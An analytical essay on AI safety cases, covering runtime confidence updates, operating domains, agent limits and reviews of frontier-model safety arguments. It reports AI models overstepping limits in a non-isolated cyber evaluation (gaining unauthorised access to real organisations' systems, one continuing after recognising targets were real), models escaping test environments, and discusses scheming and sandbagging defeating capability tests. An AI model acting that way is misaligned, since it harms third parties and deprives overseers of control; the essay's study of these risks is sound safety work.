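In another model by Bishop, finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. This improvement depends on people reporting incidents and acting on them. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the fatal Boeing 737 Max crashes as a case in which the manufacturer did not follow established safety requirements and the regulator's oversight was weak.

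### Updating confidence while the system runs

An operator who recalculates only after months of service may react too late to a problem that appears in a single afternoon. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) use a safety performance indicator to update the confidence in a claim every few frames. Their example is a traffic cone detector that a car uses to recognise construction sites.

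Subjective logic describes a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief b that it is true, disbelief d, and uncertainty u, the part that the evidence has not yet settled. A single probability of 0.5 could mean strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. Subjective logic separates these, because u is close to 0 in the first case and equal to 1 in the second. From r favourable and s unfavourable observations, the usual formulas are

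b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

In tests before use, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. This gives belief b = 0.956, disbelief d = 0.043 and uncertainty u = 0.001. Herd and colleagues then raised the uncertainty by hand because they were not sure how good the test data were.

The updates work as follows, with invented figures for a claim about the shuttle's detector:

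1. The claim starts with 94 favourable observations and 4 unfavourable ones, so b = 0.94, d = 0.04 and u = 0.02.
2. A monitor checks the next ten frames. In the version by Herd and colleagues, a frame is a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Suppose three of the shuttle's ten frames are violations. The indicator then has a belief of 7/12 ≈ 0.58, a disbelief of 3/12 = 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.17.
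3. An operation called cumulative fusion pools the old and new evidence. The totals are now 101 favourable and 7 unfavourable, so b falls slightly to 0.92 and u to 0.018.
4. A second operation, the refuting challenger, moves part of the belief to disbelief and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. The more violations there are, the more it moves. If it moves a share equal to the indicator's disbelief, 25%, then b drops to 0.69 and d rises to 0.29.

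Without the last step, three violations would hardly change the result. Herd and colleagues add it so that confidence falls at once when something goes wrong and recovers slowly, and they make clear that the result is not an ordinary Bayesian update. In the shuttle example, b would return to 0.94 after about 46 more ten-frame windows without a violation.

They tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator with a widely used type of object detector. In one scene the detector misjudged several cones, probably because some hid others. Belief in the claim fell and then slowly recovered, ending lower than it began but with less uncertainty. Belief rose during a stretch without violations. Some uncertainty remained after a shorter night-time drive because there were too few observations.

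The scores in the experiment move in the intended direction, but Herd and colleagues did not compare them with how the detector performed later. The experiment therefore shows only that a belief of 0.69 means "worse than before".

The monitor is also too lenient. It counts a frame with no cones nearby as favourable, so a long drive on an empty road would raise confidence in the cone detector. A detector that missed four out of ten cones in every frame would never cause a violation, even though tests before use suggested a miss rate below one in twenty. Skipping empty frames and choosing a stricter limit would easily fix both problems.

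The method's assumption that each window is independent of the last is harder to deal with. At ten frames per second, the 46 windows would take 46 seconds, and the camera might film the same few pedestrians throughout. Herd and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Their simulator also gave them the position of every cone, which no operator has on a real road. The shuttle's operator would have to compare the camera with the laser scanner, or have people check recordings later.

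Herd and colleagues suggest that a fleet operator could act when disbelief passes a limit, such as by adding human oversight or avoiding certain situations. To stop the service from switching back and forth, the operator could wait until a drop has lasted for a set time. But waiting is risky when a detector may be missing pedestrians, so the shuttle's operator might slow the vehicle at the first violation and wait only before deciding whether to withdraw it. Regulators may prefer periodic summaries of how each violation affected the safety case and what the operator did about it.

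## General-purpose AI without a fixed operating domain

The shuttle's developers built it for one route, so they could write down the conditions on that route before they collected any evidence. A company that trains a general-purpose AI model has no single setting to describe, because users mostly decide what the model does. The same model may summarise a patient's notes, write software for a robot or help somebody break into a computer.

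Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can evaluate the risks of a general-purpose model without a defined operating envelope, because it has too many applications, each with its own risks. She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle for every purpose.

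The number of uses is not the only difficulty. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers train these models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what they can do. A model's behaviour also changes with the wording of a request, with further training and with the software around it. If a company builds a product on another company's model, the supplier may update that model without notice.

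### One risk assessment per application

Khlaaf proposes an ODD for AI systems with five categories: the application, the people involved, the "vector" (the part of the system through which harm arises, such as the training data or an interface), the protected characteristics of people who might be harmed, and the assets at stake. Assessors go through every category for each hazard. In one of her examples, a program for recognising skin cancer is trained on data that under-represent some groups. The application is human health, the vector is the training data and the protected characteristic is race. The program may therefore miss cancers on darker skin.

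She asks developers who want to offer a model in many fields to do a separate risk assessment for each intended use. This greatly reduces the work in each assessment. Her basic lists contain 17 applications, 8 kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, which makes 17 × 8 × 19 × 7 = 18,088 combinations before counting the vector. Choosing one application leaves 1,064, many of which will be irrelevant.

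However, her categories are more useful for finding hazards than for setting limits. The shuttle's ODD allows 2.5 mm of rain per hour, and the shuttle has a sensor to measure it. "Human health" has no such threshold. Someone who asks for a low-potassium recipe may be a curious cook or a patient with failing kidneys, and the model receives the same words from both. Protected characteristics and assets describe who or what could be harmed, so they belong in a hazard analysis more than in a description of operating conditions.

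Her proposal also works better for an organization that uses a model than for the company that trained it. A hospital can assess the one use it plans, but the developer would have to assess every use it intends to allow, and some users will use the model in ways the developer never intended.

### What can do the work of an ODD

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and notes that deployment has many types and degrees. So a developer can still argue that one particular release is safe without claiming that the model is safe everywhere.

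Several proposals from 2026 do something similar for agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. The proposals mostly concern agents with a narrow job. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes narrow agents from general-purpose ones by the scope of tasks they support, and counts a coding agent that can edit files, run commands and use the internet as general-purpose.

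For banks and insurers, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) defines an ODD by the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure, among other things. It lists 52 candidate use cases, with more expected. When several agents work together, the domain also includes the messages, tasks and credentials they pass to each other. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines an "operational envelope" that includes the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, properties that must always hold, and regulatory rules. A certificate ties the test evidence to one version of the agent. For military agents, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that a bounded mission could be the first claim testers have to specify.

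The most formal version is in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026). If W is the set of all situations, the ODD is a certified subset W_ODD, and every later guarantee lapses outside it. The subset excludes situations that are forbidden as well as those that are physically too difficult. A robot may be able to get through a crowded hospital corridor, for example, but hospital policy may bar it at certain hours. The system estimates the risk that the current situation w is outside the ODD,

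R = P(w ∉ W_ODD),

and uses R to choose its safety margins. A fixed rule then answers yes or no, which makes the decision easier to audit. This resembles the shuttle's early stop when its rain sensor may be reading low. For a language model, though, w may include what the user intends to do with the answer, and no sensor measures that.

Four kinds of limit recur in this work, and developers can combine them. Suppose the shuttle's operator uses a general-purpose model as an agent that proposes new timetables:

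| Limit | For the timetable agent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses and users | Three schedulers may use it, for timetables only | A scheduler asks it to diagnose a braking fault |
| Tools and access | It can read bookings and propose a timetable, but cannot reach the shuttle's controls | An engineer connects it to the control network to save time |
| Surrounding safeguards | A separate program rejects any timetable with more than 11% of hours at dusk | The program has the wrong sunset times for December |
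| Period of validity | Six months, or until the supplier changes the model | The supplier changes the model and tells nobody |

The rule about permitted uses is the weakest of these, because it depends on people obeying it, and an attacker will not. A limit on access holds whatever the model does, if it is set up correctly. The separate program is useful because the danger is measurable. It can reject a bad timetable without information about why the agent proposed it. If the agent also answered tenants' emails, no equally simple program could check whether an answer was misleading.

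*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* adds that an agent should recognise when a request or resource lies outside its domain, and then halt, refuse or escalate. The model whose reliability is in doubt would then be checking its own limits, whereas the shuttle's rain sensor is separate from its pedestrian detector.

### A test environment that was not isolated

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a case in which this kind of self-check mostly failed. To measure how well its Claude models can attack computers, Anthropic sets them exercises against fictional targets. It ran the exercises without the classifiers and monitoring that normally prevent misuse, to find out what the models could do, so safety depended on the test environment being isolated.

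Anthropic assumed that the test environment had no internet access, and its prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without it. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments Anthropic was using, the models did have internet access. Three models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In one incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, malicious software was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

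The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic found them in late July, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed that some of its own models had escaped from a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic found the problem in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. The isolation may have failed more often than that, since a model could have had internet access throughout a run without using it. A more capable model might also find and use an open connection more often, so the figure gives little assurance about future runs.

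The assumption was specific, and Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every connection before the tests could have exposed the problem. But the two companies misunderstood each other, which suggests that neither was clearly responsible for the assumption. The error also weakened two protections at once. The isolation was missing, and the models' safety training was less likely to help because they had been told in the prompt that every target was fictional. As with the software and the safety driver in Tempe, multiplying the two probabilities of failure would have underestimated the risk.

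The three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. The newest model, built for internal research, stopped, but Anthropic says it had already gone further than it should have.

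Anthropic warns that these isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, so they do not establish that newer models are better at stopping. However, they show that an operator cannot yet rely on an agent to notice the limits of its domain. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, but it is judging its own conduct. At the time, it was discussing an independent review with the evaluation organisation METR.

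### Scope that begins before deployment

A safety case limited to deployment would not have covered these tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to models deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. It seems unclear whether a test run counts as internal deployment.

In practice, OpenAI has also treated training as needing prior evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that its models' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, together with early signs of dangerous cyber capabilities in a coming model, made better safeguards more urgent at every stage of training. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI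 puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying its largest planned run would wait while it established "more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

If the decision is whether to start a training run, the operating conditions are those of the training environment: which systems the model can reach, who monitors it, and how much its abilities may grow before somebody tests it again. Training also changes the system that the safety case describes, a difficulty that the shuttle's safety case does not have. OpenAI planned to gather evidence from smaller runs, so it would also need reasons to believe that the results apply to the large one. In Assurance 2.0, a doubt about whether they apply would be an interior doubt.

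### Attacks that nobody has seen

Some of the most serious doubts about general-purpose models concern harms that nobody can yet describe. Barrett and colleagues analysed a cyber-misuse argument from a template by Goemans and others (2024). It is an inability argument, in which developers try to show that a model cannot cause the harm. Its top claim, that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, rests on two sub-claims. The first is that the model would not make attackers who use conventional methods more effective in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The second is that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

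Developers can test the sub-claim about conventional attacks, but they cannot test a model's ability to carry out an attack that nobody understands. For such attacks, the template relies on monitoring after deployment and on the seven-day limit for taking the model offline.

Barrett and colleagues used 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, in their version of the Delphi method to estimate how likely an investigation was to confirm each doubt in the template. The estimates were 71% for the doubt that cyber risks may outpace monitoring and 69% for the doubt that victims may keep serious attacks secret. Ten repetitions gave similar figures, but copies of one model may share the same errors.

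Barrett and colleagues found that the doubt about monitoring leads to a problem that Assurance 2.0 cannot easily resolve:

1. The developers cannot test for unknown attacks, so they monitor for them.
2. They are not sure that the monitoring will detect an attack in time, and they cannot remove this doubt.
3. Before they can accept it, they have to estimate how likely an undetected attack is and how much harm it would do.
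4. They cannot estimate either, because they do not know what the attack would be.

Doubt about bugs in the shuttle's braking software was milder than doubt about unknown cyberattacks, which have no obvious worst case. The software's developers could at least calculate one from the number of dismissed alarms.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers could place more emphasis on resilience and argue that it will be sufficient. They do not develop the idea, but it is attractive because attacks have far more possible causes than effects. A hospital with good backups can restore deleted records however the attackers got in. Resilience can also provide the missing worst case. Suppose an attack begins on one machine and the number of infected machines doubles every day, reaching 128 after seven days and 16,384 after fourteen. A week's delay in the monitoring is then disastrous. But if the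 hospital has divided its network so that nothing can spread beyond 500 machines, that limit holds however late the monitoring is.

The limit of 500 holds only if the divisions do, though, and a novel attack might cross them. Backups don't help patients whose records have been stolen and published. Taking the model offline doesn't stop malicious software it has already written. The developer also doesn't run the hospital's network. If the argument depends on thousands of organisations keeping good backups, each of them has a duty to do so, and most don't know about it.

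OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. Recovery could work in this case because the users were OpenAI's own staff, people noticed the failures, and the company could withdraw the model. Most of these advantages are missing when an attacker uses a public model and wants to remain hidden.

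Resilience therefore helps with effects that people can reverse or contain. Developers no longer have to list every attack, but they do have to argue that their list of effects is complete. This leaves a deductiveness doubt that others can examine. Barrett and colleagues mention a more modest top claim of the form "the probability of harm above a certain cost is no more than Z%". A limit on how far damage can spread supports this claim much better than it supports a claim of no unacceptable risk. For harms that nobody can reverse, developers would do better to restrict who can use the model.

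### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviews it using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Google DeepMind clarified the safety case's top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft of the review, but the reviewers otherwise had little contact with the company.

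The argument is short. Let H mean that a misaligned model causes severe harm, S that it is as good at stealth as the most skilled humans, and A that it has basic situational awareness, meaning that it can work out enough about its own circumstances. Google DeepMind claims that

H → (S ∧ A),

and that its tests show ¬S ∨ ¬A. It follows that ¬H.

This has the advantage that the case holds if the model lacks at least one of the two abilities. If the company were 80% confident that the model lacked each ability, and the two inabilities were independent, it could be 1 − 0.2² = 96% confident that the model lacked at least one. But both conclusions rest on tests of the same model. A model that deliberately did badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, could appear to lack both abilities. The reviewers object that the case does not rule this out.

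The reviewers still think Google DeepMind's argument compares well with most public justifications for deploying such models. Its top claim is clear and does not require proving that the model is aligned, which would be harder. Google DeepMind also set out the structure of the argument, released its tests for others to use and listed some possible defeaters, which made the review possible.

Their main complaint about scope is that the case covers "internal deployment" without specifying which teams will use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Chrome and Gmail. A model that helps a few researchers has far fewer opportunities to cause harm than one that helps to maintain those products. The case also leaves unclear whether "the model" includes tools, long-term memory and safeguards. A similar claim about the shuttle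 would be that it is safe "on private land", without specifying the site, the speed or the sensors.

The safety case also doesn't include a period of validity. Google DeepMind assumes in the model's documentation that if one model stays below an alert threshold, later models will not reach the dangerous level before the next regular test. The reviewers reply that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities the model lacks according to the case, since situational awareness, for example, makes a product more useful. They want the case to list the observed behaviour that would invalidate it. An expiry date alone would be a poor substitute, since abilities may improve a great deal before then.

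The reviewers judge that the test results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They reach the same two verdicts on situational awareness. They give no numbers because the probabilities would be highly subjective and the tests overlap. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful".

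They also dispute the premise that severe harm requires stealth. Two software failures caused severe harm without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

The CrowdStrike outage is a stronger example than Knight Capital's loss. The safety case does not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion or a certain number of casualties. The CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, but Knight Capital's loss does not reach the threshold. Both events were accidents, and a deliberate saboteur might have needed some stealth to get the same change through a review, though perhaps much less than the most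 skilled humans have.

The reviewers' last objection is to how Google DeepMind treats the defeaters it listed. The company calls them important but maintains that the case will hold in the near future. The reviewers infer that it considers the remaining risks acceptable, but they found no estimate of those risks and no explanation of why anyone should accept them, so the case is unfinished under the rules of Assurance 2.0.

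Some of this criticism may be harsher than the case deserves. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they applied the standards for a deployment decision. To counter the developers' bias, they also set out to show that the system was unsafe. Bloomfield helped invent the method they used, so a reviewer with a different method might have objected to other things. The reviewers themselves say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to Google DeepMind. But the undefined scope would be a problem under any method, because nobody can judge whether the evidence is sufficient without knowing where people will use the model.

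### A register of what the decision-maker does not understand

An executive who has to approve a model may not understand the tests, the argument or the objections. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a safety case is no longer good evidence that the people who wrote it understand the system, because companies work under time pressure and AI tools can write documents that sound coherent even if nobody understands the subject.

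They propose that the decision-maker write a personal statement, which includes a "residual-incomprehension register". Each entry names something in the safety case and answers two questions. Does the decision-maker grasp it, either fully, partially, only in its role, or not at all? And does the decision depend on grasping it? Here is how the director of the shuttle service might fill in the register before approving the timetable agent:

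| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What the director does |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model arrives at a timetable | Role only | No, because a separate program checks every timetable | Records the gap |
| How that program determines when dusk begins | Partial | Yes | Asks the engineer to explain it and tries a date in December |
| Whether the supplier can change the model without notice | Not at all | Yes | Withholds approval until the contract is clear |

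If the decision depends on something the director does not understand, the director can either learn it, rely on someone who understands it and record why that person deserves trust, or refuse to decide. The proposal finds entries by applying a fixed set of prompts to each claim, assumption and piece of evidence, much as engineers do in a hazard study. It also treats unease as a reason to search further. If the unease remains after the investigation, it becomes a defeater.

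The director should also know which parts of the case are deliberate simplifications. The 11% limit comes from a calculation that treats every hour at dusk as equally dangerous. Nobody believes they are, but the calculation shows clearly why the timetable matters. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues call such a simplification a "felicitous falsehood". Unlike an assumption, which might turn out to be true, it is untrue from the start and useful only while it is close enough to the truth for the decision. This one might not be close enough if most of the late trips ran in the last few minutes before the light limit.

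They tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for its products, playing the roles themselves. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them out, so nobody knows how well the tests work. The exercise also revealed a practical obstacle. The robotics company would benefit from a safety case for the model it is buying, just as a manufacturer uses a supplier's safety case for a component, but developers of the most advanced models do not currently provide these to customers.

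The register's second question is weak because people who do not understand something may also not realise that their decision depends on it. A manager approving tests like Anthropic's could have written that they did not know how the outside firm had configured its network, and that this did not matter. The register would be more useful if every "no" needed a reason. Here the reason would have been "because the environment is isolated", which an engineer could have checked before the first test.
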